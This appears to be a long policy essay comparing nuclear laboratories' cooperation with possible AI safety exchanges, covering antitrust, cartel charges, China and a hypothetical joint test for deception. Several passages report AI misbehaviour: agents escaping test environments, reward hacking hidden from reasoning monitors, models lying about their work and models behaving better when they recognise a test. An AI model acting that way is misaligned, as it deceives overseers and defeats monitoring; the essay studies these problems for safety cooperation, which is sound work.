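| OpenAI-Anthropic tests, 2025 | Yes, though each team ran its own tests | Strong: both gave access and published results | Apparently each company for its own tests | One round, no known repeat |
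| Forum's information-sharing agreement | Some, through the Forum | Expected of all members, but nobody publishes who gives what | Members' fees | In force since March 2025, voluntary |
| Forum's workstreams and jailbreak ratings | Yes, in working groups | Members contribute expertise to a common product | Members' fees and staff time | Continuing; the ratings are a first version |
| AI Safety Fund | Little: grants go to outside researchers | Results are open to companies that did not pay | Founding members and philanthropists | Until the remaining money runs out |
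| Nuclear classifier | Between Anthropic and government specialists | One-sided: Anthropic offers its approach to the Forum | Anthropic and the US government, shares unpublished | In use at Anthropic; use elsewhere unknown |
| Embedded evaluators | With evaluators, not rivals | One-sided: the company gives access | Unclear | Begun at Anthropic, voluntary |
| White House accord | With auditors, not rivals | The same commitments for six companies | Each company hires its own auditor | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December |
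| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | In a working group, membership unpublished | Common rules planned | Not announced | Not yet launched |

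## Whether AI companies resemble weapons laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic could copy what Los Alamos and VNIIEF did. They could send engineers to work at each other's offices, start with easy subjects and move on to sensitive ones. The case for doing so is an argument from analogy:

1. The laboratories' exchanges made Russian nuclear weapons and material safer.
2. Certain features of the exchanges, such as repeated contact between the people who did the work, explain why.
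3. Frontier AI developers resemble the laboratories in the respects that made those features work.
4. So the same features would probably help AI developers make their models safer.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good for equipment installed at Russian sites, while the second premise rests on a few cases. Even if both are true, the conclusion could be false if AI companies differ from weapons laboratories in a relevant way. An important question is whether engineers at AI companies can discuss safety without revealing what their employers most want to protect. Many other differences are irrelevant. For example, a warhead can destroy a city and a chatbot cannot, but that doesn't affect whether engineers who meet often come to trust each other.

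### What researchers have done with nuclear comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, examines 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with the invention of the bomb, strategy between great powers, international agencies and the regulation of power stations. Of the studies she discusses, only Ding's looks at rivals helping each other with nuclear safety.

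The scholars Hatz reviewed tend to reject the popular "arms race" label for AI as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy and is not a single weapon. Many of them also doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work. Software changes quickly and is harder to monitor than uranium, which inspectors can weigh. The agency has also had trouble enforcing its own rules.

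Hatz still defends the comparison. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, examples of what to avoid, and proof that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be much alike. Copying the laboratories' cooperation would mean moving a working arrangement from one field to another, which Hatz accepts requires close similarity. She also passes on a warning from other researchers that we can see only how history went, not how it would have gone otherwise. That warning applies fully to the laboratory exchange, which began as the Soviet Union collapsed.

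### Secrets and safety knowledge

Governments keep warhead designs secret for decades, and the secrets stay valuable because the designs change so little. Nearly all American warheads date from the Cold War. An AI developer's training methods may be very valuable one year and appear in a competitor's paper the next. Anyone who steals its model weights, however, has the finished model, because the weights are the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium to build the weapon.

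AI researchers can also take secrets with them when they move to a competitor, whereas no designer at Los Alamos could quit and take a job in Sarov. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had previously worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project and argues that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would not keep an AI team far ahead of its rivals. If Ord is right, a developer that shares a method with a competitor often gives up only a short lead.

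Capability spillover is a more serious problem. The Americans could pay for better fences around Russian plutonium stores without strengthening Russian weapons, but AI safety research often improves the product as well. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research and became a standard way of making chatbots useful. A company that taught a rival to do this better would help it win customers.

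Other safety knowledge is easier to separate from commercial secrets. An account of how an agent got out of its test environment would help a rival contain its own agents but do little for its sales. The weapons laboratories also had some knowledge that was easy to separate and some that was not, but they had classification rules that defined what they could share. An AI company has to decide this for itself, and a test result that looks harmless may reveal to a competitor that a valuable ability is within reach.

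### Owners, money and speed

Los Alamos lost no income when it showed Russian specialists how to catch an employee smuggling out plutonium. AI companies, however, sell competing products, and their safety staff feel the pressure of that competition. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Jan Leike, who resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

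Leike then joined Anthropic, a kind of move that would have been unusual for a weapons scientist. Paul White of Los Alamos met many of the same Russians from the 1980s into the 2000s, and the six laboratories still exist. Turnover between AI companies has mixed effects on trust. Researchers who change employers keep their old friends and bring tacit knowledge with them, so two rival safety teams may know each other well before any formal exchange begins. But the company that loses a researcher may lose its best contact with a third firm.

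Money would cause less trouble for AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic can each pay for their own part, so neither would need to audit the other's spending or feel that it was accepting charity. They also lack the desperation that helped persuade VNIIEF to sign contracts in 1994.

Near-equality helped the laboratories cooperate, because neither expected to lose much by talking to the other. It may hinder cooperation between companies, because a small lead is worth a lot when competitors are close together. Hatz describes a model of technology races, by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous. In the same model, investment in safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Safety exchanges could therefore speed up a race even if they work as intended.

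Speed is the hardest difference to overcome. Six years passed between the Joint Verification Experiment and the warhead agreement, and the weapons hardly changed in that time. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models in 2025, OpenAI had already released a newer model. The companies' researchers start from a better position because they read the same papers and often have former colleagues in common, so they would not need years to find out whether the other side is competent. But finding out whether it keeps its promises would still take time, and the weapons laboratories' record contains no example of rivals doing that in months.

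### Los Alamos and Livermore

How well the analogy works also depends on which developers are involved. An American and a Chinese developer are subject to rival governments, as Los Alamos and VNIIEF were. Two American companies are subject to the same government, so Los Alamos and Livermore, which have competed for more than seventy years and regularly check each other's work, may be a better comparison.

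The US government set up the Livermore laboratory in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little on the hydrogen bomb. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), Livermore was meant to try different designs from those of Los Alamos, and its first few failed in tests in 1953 and 1954. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. When a test gave disappointing results, they shared them with each other and with Sandia to find the flaw. Los Alamos also showed that Livermore's X-ray laser, which was to be powered by a nuclear explosion, could not work.

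Reviews became more important after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Designers can no longer test a weapon by exploding it, so the best available check is a second team that does the calculation differently. Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves under pressure, so they have more reason to believe an answer they both reach. When their answers differ, they look for the cause, and they have settled some long-standing disagreements about plutonium this way.

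In 2008 the laboratory directors and the National Nuclear Security Administration started a regular procedure, which Congress later funded. Under this procedure, the director of Los Alamos, for example, asks questions about the safety or reliability of one of his laboratory's warheads. A team at Livermore builds its own simulation of the warhead and reports directly to him. He then uses its findings and his own designers' response in his annual letter on the state of the arsenal. No funding depends on the result, and current and former directors told the National Academies that the procedure succeeds because it has "no winner and no loser".

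A contest to design a new warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, went much worse. Each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting in front of managers and officials, including people from the Defense Department, which would have received the weapon. The criticism improved both designs but left resentment that had not faded by 2015. Congress cancelled the project before anyone built a prototype. The National Academies recommended that in future competing engineers criticise each other's work, and have a chance to answer, before outsiders see the results.

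The same two laboratories took part in both exercises, so a lack of skill or familiarity cannot explain the difference. The audience and the stakes are more likely causes, although the cancellation must have added to the bitterness. The evidence comes largely from the laboratories, which like the 2008 procedure and have an interest in keeping two design teams. Still, it shows that organisations can examine each other's most sensitive work and continue to compete.

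When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they published the results, so their customers could read them. The Energy Department can require its weapons laboratories to cooperate, and their staff already hold security clearances that let them discuss warheads. OpenAI and Anthropic have no common owner, and nobody can order OpenAI to open an unreleased model to Anthropic.

The National Academies' committee also heard a concern that Los Alamos and Livermore could lose some of the independence that makes their reviews useful, because scientists now move between them more often and officials encourage them to share codes. The same concern applies to AI companies, which hire from each other and build their models in similar ways, so a rival's tests may miss the same faults as the developer's own.

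### What antitrust law allows

Two companies that want to review each other's work also have to consider section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

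Felstead thinks that under this test companies could probably defend testing each other's models, telling each other about accidents and even building a model together for safety research. Their defence would be weaker if their engineers also discussed prices or release dates, which could help the companies coordinate. A joint pause in development is the hardest case. A company is safe if it stops on its own, since it has made no agreement, or if a law requires it to stop. But if several companies sign a contract to stop whenever a model fails a test, a court may treat the contract as a restriction of output. Having an independent auditor run the tests would strengthen their defence but not guarantee its success.

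In 2025 Felstead proposed several ways to reduce the uncertainty about antitrust law. A 1993 law already requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and lets the ventures limit their potential damages, but it doesn't cover restrictions on output. Congress could add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger. It could also pass a law modeled on the 2015 one that exempts companies from antitrust rules when they exchange information about cyberattacks. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. A company could also ask the Justice Department how it would view a particular plan.

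Felstead admits that most safety cooperation is probably legal already, but he worries that cautious companies will avoid it anyway. He suggests in his 2026 article that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already on sale. This is a guess, and companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from rivals.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September 2026 that the company could work with Anthropic and Google on safety without an antitrust waiver, and cited the airline industry as a precedent. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI and about cyber or biological threats. The bill had become part of the annual defence bill, but any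 AI proposal was unlikely to pass in 2026.

Amodei, by contrast, wrote that companies would need a waiver to coordinate the pace of development. He and Lehane may not disagree, since swapping test results is much easier to defend than slowing down together. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

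The legal debate still centres on pace. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and whether existing rules are enough.

Unlike the weapons laboratories, American AI companies don't need permission before they talk to other developers about safety. But a regulator, a state or a customer can sue them afterwards for doing so, whereas nobody could sue Los Alamos for talking to Sarov.

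### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to the leading companies' plans on broader grounds. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but says a few dominant firms are acting as "a cartel by any other name", using fear to get competition rules relaxed and to dictate terms to everyone else.

Gomez's best example is the credit rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three of them and never published how other firms could qualify. The companies whose bonds the agencies rated paid their fees. Twenty-five years later there were still only three official agencies, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez also cites European carmakers, which won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing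 that safety required them to control who sold and repaired their cars.

The comparison with rating agencies fits the planned standards authority uncomfortably well. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose July proposal inspired it, expected the industry to provide most of the money for such a body. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with these companies, but he is not the only critic. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also accuses the big developers of wanting "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), although they also suggest how companies could hold safety talks.

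One reply is that the companies are too competitive to form a cartel. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to join one. This is a good reason to doubt that the companies will jointly hold back products. It is a weaker answer to Gomez, because three companies that compete for customers could still write rules that a smaller firm cannot afford to follow. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) gives a better answer. It recommends that governments accept the companies' offer to help set standards, but include public officials and civil society and make the results binding.

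Gomez mostly objects to who makes the rules and how fast companies may go. An engineer who warns a competitor about a new jailbreak neither sets rules nor slows anyone down. Even so, an exchange limited to the largest companies gives them safety knowledge that others lack, and Cohere was not among the six signatories of the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement. The weapons laboratories never faced this complaint in the same form, because both governments wanted to keep newcomers out of nuclear weapons development and few people saw that as a question of fairness to consumers.

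### Chinese developers and distillation

American AI companies accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models. Claims Journal reports that the Banks-Schiff bill would let the American companies tell each other about Chinese attempts to extract data. Suspicion of China therefore gives them another reason to cooperate with each other.

It also makes contact with Chinese developers harder to defend, because testing a model and distilling it both begin with sending it questions and recording the answers. Distillation generally takes far more answers than a safety test, so a limit on the number of questions would reduce the risk. But the most useful safety tests look for a model's dangerous abilities, often with some safeguards removed, and American officials would be especially reluctant to let a Chinese company see those answers.

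The US government has already shown that it can control foreign access to a private company's model. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June the government moved to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos.

The distillation dispute puts Chinese AI developers where Chinese weapons scientists were after the Cox report, when almost any contact looked like an opportunity for theft. This time, there was no publicly known safety exchange for the dispute to end. Chinese participants in a safety exchange may also want Americans to acknowledge that Chinese models are not just copies. General Qian wanted similar acknowledgment for his weapons scientists.

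A test like the one OpenAI and Anthropic ran would be hard to make reciprocal between American and Chinese developers. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have released the weights of many of their models, so an American company can download and test these without asking. The Chinese side would be requesting access to closed American models and offering little new access in return. But its engineers know about accidents and failed safeguards that they have never published, and American companies cannot get that knowledge by downloading the models.

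## Which design features could carry over

An engineer who knows why a safeguard failed can explain the failure without handing over a model. The weapons laboratories found several ways to make such conversations possible. Whether AI developers should copy one of these methods depends on what it did for the laboratories, whether the reason it worked also applies between AI companies, and what could make it fail there.

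### Technical focus

The scientists who met in Sarov and Los Alamos usually had something to build or measure. With a definite task, each side could see whether the other did what it had promised, and security officers had something specific to approve.

An AI company could likewise learn from joint work whether a rival keeps its word about a borrowed test or a lowered safeguard. The main danger is capability spillover, which is far more likely in some subjects than in others.

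*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas, with the United States and China as its main example. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared software and computers, and evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. The paper assesses four risks in each area. Cooperation could advance the most capable AI worldwide, help a rival gain ground, expose sensitive information about other technologies, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

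| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps a rival gain ground | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

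Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise avoiding any of the four. Infrastructure is the hardest because a computer bought for safety research can also train a harmful system. Evaluations are harder because testers try to get the best performance out of a model, and the methods that achieve this can also improve the product. For example, testers found that models do better when told to "think step by step", and some developers now build that instruction into their models.

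These ratings are the researchers' own judgements and cover only risks. Protocols are safe largely because they contain what everybody already knows, so participants also learn less from them. In the 1988 verification experiment, which the paper cites as a precedent, the two sides learned something new about each other's test sites.

RAND's commentary on China is more cautious. It suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation and instead talk about risk management and incident reporting, because many safety methods have a second use. A test that measures whether a model can help with a cyberattack can also help to train that skill. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to developers who cannot buy the best chips. Even a method that only made Chinese AI more reliable might encourage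 China to use that AI in military systems before it was reliable enough. American officials similarly worried that better launch controls might lead Pakistan's army to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness.

RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter if progress speeds up. That argument is stronger now than when RAND published it in January 2025, because AI has begun to speed up AI development.

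*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) is more optimistic. The paper came out of a workshop whose participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It describes safety research as separate from performance research, so that rivals can share the first and withhold the second. RAND's examples show that this is true of only some safety work.

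RAND's preferred topics are a sensible starting point for exchanges between American and Chinese developers. The Americans could also learn from these exchanges, because all three Chinese AI regulations that RAND examined required some form of incident reporting. But incident reporting is more closely tied to technical work than RAND suggests. A report that an agent left its test environment is of little use to an engineer unless it identifies the permission or software fault the agent exploited, which is technical information. A technical focus therefore carries over if the subject is narrow and has little to do with what makes a model capable.

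### Misuse or loss of control first

The nuclear exchanges arguably went furthest when they addressed threats from third parties. Work on protecting plutonium from theft reached dozens of Russian sites, while the tools for monitoring each other's weapons dismantlement went unused. Theft threatens both countries, and they can discuss it without discussing their own forces.

In AI, the closest counterpart to stealing plutonium is stealing a model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards for protecting weights while each keeps its own security measures confidential. Another third-party threat is a customer who misuses a model, for instance to plan a cyberattack. American developers already exchange most of their confidential warnings about such customers. Based on the nuclear record, misuse might therefore seem a better first topic than loss of control,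 in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can easily stop it.

This inference is weak. Theft was the most successful topic with China partly because it was nearly the only one the State Department allowed. The Joint Verification Experiment succeeded even though it was about the two superpowers' own weapons. The laboratories also discussed warhead accidents for a decade.

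Another drawback of joint tests for misuse is that checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires expert knowledge that governments guard closely. This is one reason Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as they do. Testing whether a model lies about its own work requires no such knowledge. Every developer also faces loss of control from its own products, as the escaped agents of 2026 showed, so each has reason to study it, much as every nuclear country had reason to study Chernobyl.

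Explaining why a model deceives people may require a developer to discuss how it trained the model, and companies protect that knowledge. Warnings about misuse are probably the easiest to exchange, but the nuclear record gives no good reason to postpone exchanges about loss of control. Governments might even find it easier to approve joint tests by American and Chinese developers on deception than on biology.

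### Findings that fit in a paragraph

Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology also applies to AI safety. Google published a good example of a simple finding in October 2026.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it for signs of reward hacking, getting a high score by a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning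 did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model's reasoning continued to mention hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not produce a Google product, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Google gave its rivals negative guidance. It warned them that penalizing a model's written reasoning may teach the model to hide what it is doing, but did not explain how it trains its best models. A competitor can act on this warning after reading a paragraph. As with the basic coded lock, the recipient mostly needs the idea. It also needs to check carefully that no penalty reaches the reasoning, because Google's did by mistake and another company could make the same mistake without noticing.

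Tools that interpret a model's internal activity are harder to pass on. They detect patterns in the numbers inside a model while it works, and the same pattern may mean different things in different models. The people who built the tool know which signals turned out to be misleading, and they are unlikely to have written all of it down. If Ding is right about complex technology, staff from the two companies would have to work together to transfer such a tool, and would learn about each other's models in the process. They could reveal less about their own models by starting with one that anyone can download, just as the laboratories started with unclassified physics.

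### Reciprocity

VNIIEF built better generators and Los Alamos built better instruments, so each laboratory gained from the other's visit. Each also considered the other an equal and expected to lose little from the exchange.

The leading American AI companies are in a similar position, because each has tests that the others lack. A new test can reveal something the developer never looked for. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no test for it existed yet. A model with this ability is harder to monitor, so Google would have had reason to welcome such a test from a competitor.

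An exchange could fail to be reciprocal if one partner is far ahead of the other. China had more to learn than the United States, so contact between their laboratories looked like theft. A leading AI developer that tests models jointly with a much weaker developer would face the same suspicion from its own staff and investors.

The companies can limit this risk by exchanging the same kind of access at the same time, and by finishing a small exchange before they start a larger one, as Younger and Trutnev agreed to do in 1993. They should not require reciprocity for urgent warnings, though. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a country may give safety technology away when this serves its own interests, as the United States did with the coded lock. Similarly, a developer that discovers how agents escape is safer if its competitors know too, including those that have nothing to offer in return.

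### Funding

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each cover their own costs, so they have no reason to copy the one-sided funding that led to audits and resentment in Russia.

AI developers could copy the laboratory directors, who paid for the first contacts from funds they controlled themselves. A safety team needs researchers' time and computing power to work with a rival, and product teams want both. An exchange that has to compete with the next product for computing power will probably lose. Each company could give its head of safety a fixed allowance of staff and computing power for exchanges, to use without asking the product teams. A chief executive could still take the allowance away in a bad quarter, but would have to do so openly.

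Sharing the cost of a large facility is less attractive. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a joint research cluster, modeled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, that would let several countries study large models together. But they note that ITER, an international fusion project, is nine years behind schedule. A safety exchange is too urgent for a delay that long, and they also rated shared infrastructure worst.

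Smaller developers may be unable to pay for their own participation. If a larger competitor paid for them, it would soon want a say in how they spent the money, so the Frontier Model Forum or a foundation would be a better source of funding.

### Continuity of people

Trust between the laboratories grew because the same people met repeatedly. Frontier AI developers largely lack this source of trust because their researchers change employers too often, and no agreement between companies can supply it.

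Companies can still repeat an exercise. Two teams that test each other's models every six months will get to know each other even if some members change, as long as the companies do not replace everyone at once. Each company could name two contacts with overlapping terms, so that one of them always remembers the previous round. A written record of what the teams tried would help newcomers but could not replace the tacit knowledge of someone who was there.

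The longest relationships between the United States and China may be in universities. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American researchers have worked more with Chinese researchers than with those of any other country, including on AI safety, though Americans write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors. These academics seldom know how the most capable models are trained, but they could introduce people who do. Expert contacts can also continue when relations are poor, as the nuclear security dialogue that NTI helps run has done (NTI 2026).

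RAND recommends that American specialists meet their Chinese counterparts now, because later cooperation may depend on it. As evidence, it cites the sharing of coded locks with the Soviet Union, which it attributes partly to earlier contact. This is a poor example because sharing a simple lock required hardly any contact. The exchanges with Russia in the 1990s are better evidence.

### Rules on what people may say

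Scientists at the weapons laboratories could talk fairly freely because somebody had decided beforehand which topics were allowed. These rules protected secrets and gave nervous security officers a way to check that nothing had leaked.

AI companies need such rules even more, because they have no national classification system to rely on. An engineer who is unsure whether a detail is confidential will usually say nothing, and a company lawyer will usually support that choice. A short list of permitted subjects would protect both the company and the engineer. The Forum's members have already agreed on what a recipient may do with confidential information, which is harder than agreeing on what a speaker may say. Bucknall and colleagues consider writing rules the least risky kind of cooperation, though they warn that participants sometimes use standards to advance their own interests.

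Rules can fail by going out of date. Which information is safe to share and which is sensitive changes with every new training method, and a committee that meets twice a year cannot keep up. Shoker and colleagues see an advantage in voluntary measures because they can start small and are easy to change, though this also makes them easy to drop. WSSX, for example, lapsed without anyone clearly deciding to end it. If approval is quick and the rules are revised regularly, agreed rules are the feature that AI developers could copy most directly.

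### An illustration: two developers test for deception

In a hypothetical case, two American developers, Alder and Birch, each have a new, unreleased model. Each worries that its own tests for deception miss something, so they agree to test each other's models.

The teams choose one kind of deception, in which a model makes a false claim about its own work, such as saying it checked a program when it did not. Testers can compare what the model says with a log of what it did. Each team writes tasks that tempt a model to make such claims.

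A safety researcher and a lawyer from each company first agree on the topic in writing. The list of permitted topics includes questions about false claims and excludes training methods, biology and cyberattacks. This procedure follows WSSX, but any of four government departments could block a topic under that agreement, so Alder and Birch add a time limit. A proposal goes ahead after five working days unless somebody objects and gives a reason. The lawyers also exclude prices and release dates because of antitrust law, for which the laboratories' experience offers no guidance.

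Birch's testers then go to Alder's offices and put their tasks to the model on a computer that Alder controls. They may not copy the answers. Oracle made a similar arrangement for the Russian experts who read its code. Alder limits the number of tasks so Birch cannot collect enough answers to train a model of its own. Birch does not want Alder to see the tasks in advance and train its model to pass them. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure test environments that keep test data private, which could prevent this. Before the real test, both teams run the tasks on a model that is already public, much as the Americans used unclassified plutonium in 2000.

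Two problems remain at this stage. First, Alder might present a specially well-behaved version of its model. Comparing digital fingerprints of the weights taken during the test and at release would show whether the two versions were identical. But developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so an honest company could fail this check. Second, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. This problem has no nuclear counterpart, because plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this possibility. Birch can hide its tasks among ordinary requests, but it cannot be sure that the model has not recognised them as a test.

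Each company pays its own staff, and the owner of a model pays for the computing needed to test it. This follows Bunn's proposal for future nuclear cooperation, which two rich companies can easily adopt. They run the same number of tasks on each model, even if one model costs more to run.

Birch leaves with only a yes or no to an agreed question: did the model make any false claim about its work? The laboratories' information barriers worked the same way. But a "no" is less informative for a model than it was for plutonium, because a sample has the same mass every time, while a model may lie only occasionally. Suppose Alder's model makes a false claim in one task out of a thousand, at random. It would complete 500 tasks without a false claim about 61 per cent of the time. Birch would need about 3,000 tasks to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

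Alder wants to correct its model, so it needs more than a yes or a no. It keeps all the answers, and Birch's testers explain the failures they found. The barrier works in only one direction, and imperfectly, because the testers have to read some answers to explain them. Alder can first have a program compare the model's claims with the log and show the testers only the answers that do not match.

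The two teams discuss the failures in private, and the owner can reply, before anyone else sees the results. This step follows the National Academies' advice after the bitter contest between Los Alamos and Livermore. Two months later, the companies publish their method, the yes-or-no results and what each has corrected. WSSX offers little guidance on publication because its participants answered to governments, whereas private companies have to show the public and the courts that they were discussing safety and not dividing up the market. The two companies also promise not to use the results in advertising, since a company that expects to see its failures in a rival's sales pitch will not agree to a second round.

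Suppose Birch sues Alder over a patent. The exchange has its own contract, which continues until one company gives 60 days' notice, so the lawsuit does not automatically end it. If Birch does give notice, both companies must still protect what they learned, as WSSX required. A named engineer at each company remains available for warnings about escaped agents, and the Forum provides a second channel, as civilian nuclear regulators did after the Cox report. A government order to stop, or a takeover by an owner opposed to cooperation, would end all of these arrangements.

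Alder and Birch also need a rule for testers who change employers, a problem that hardly ever came up between Los Alamos and Sarov. One of Birch's testers may leave for a third developer a month after reading Alder's answers. The testers could sign a personal promise of confidentiality that lasts for a year. By then most of what they saw will be out of date, and a longer promise might discourage good researchers from taking part.
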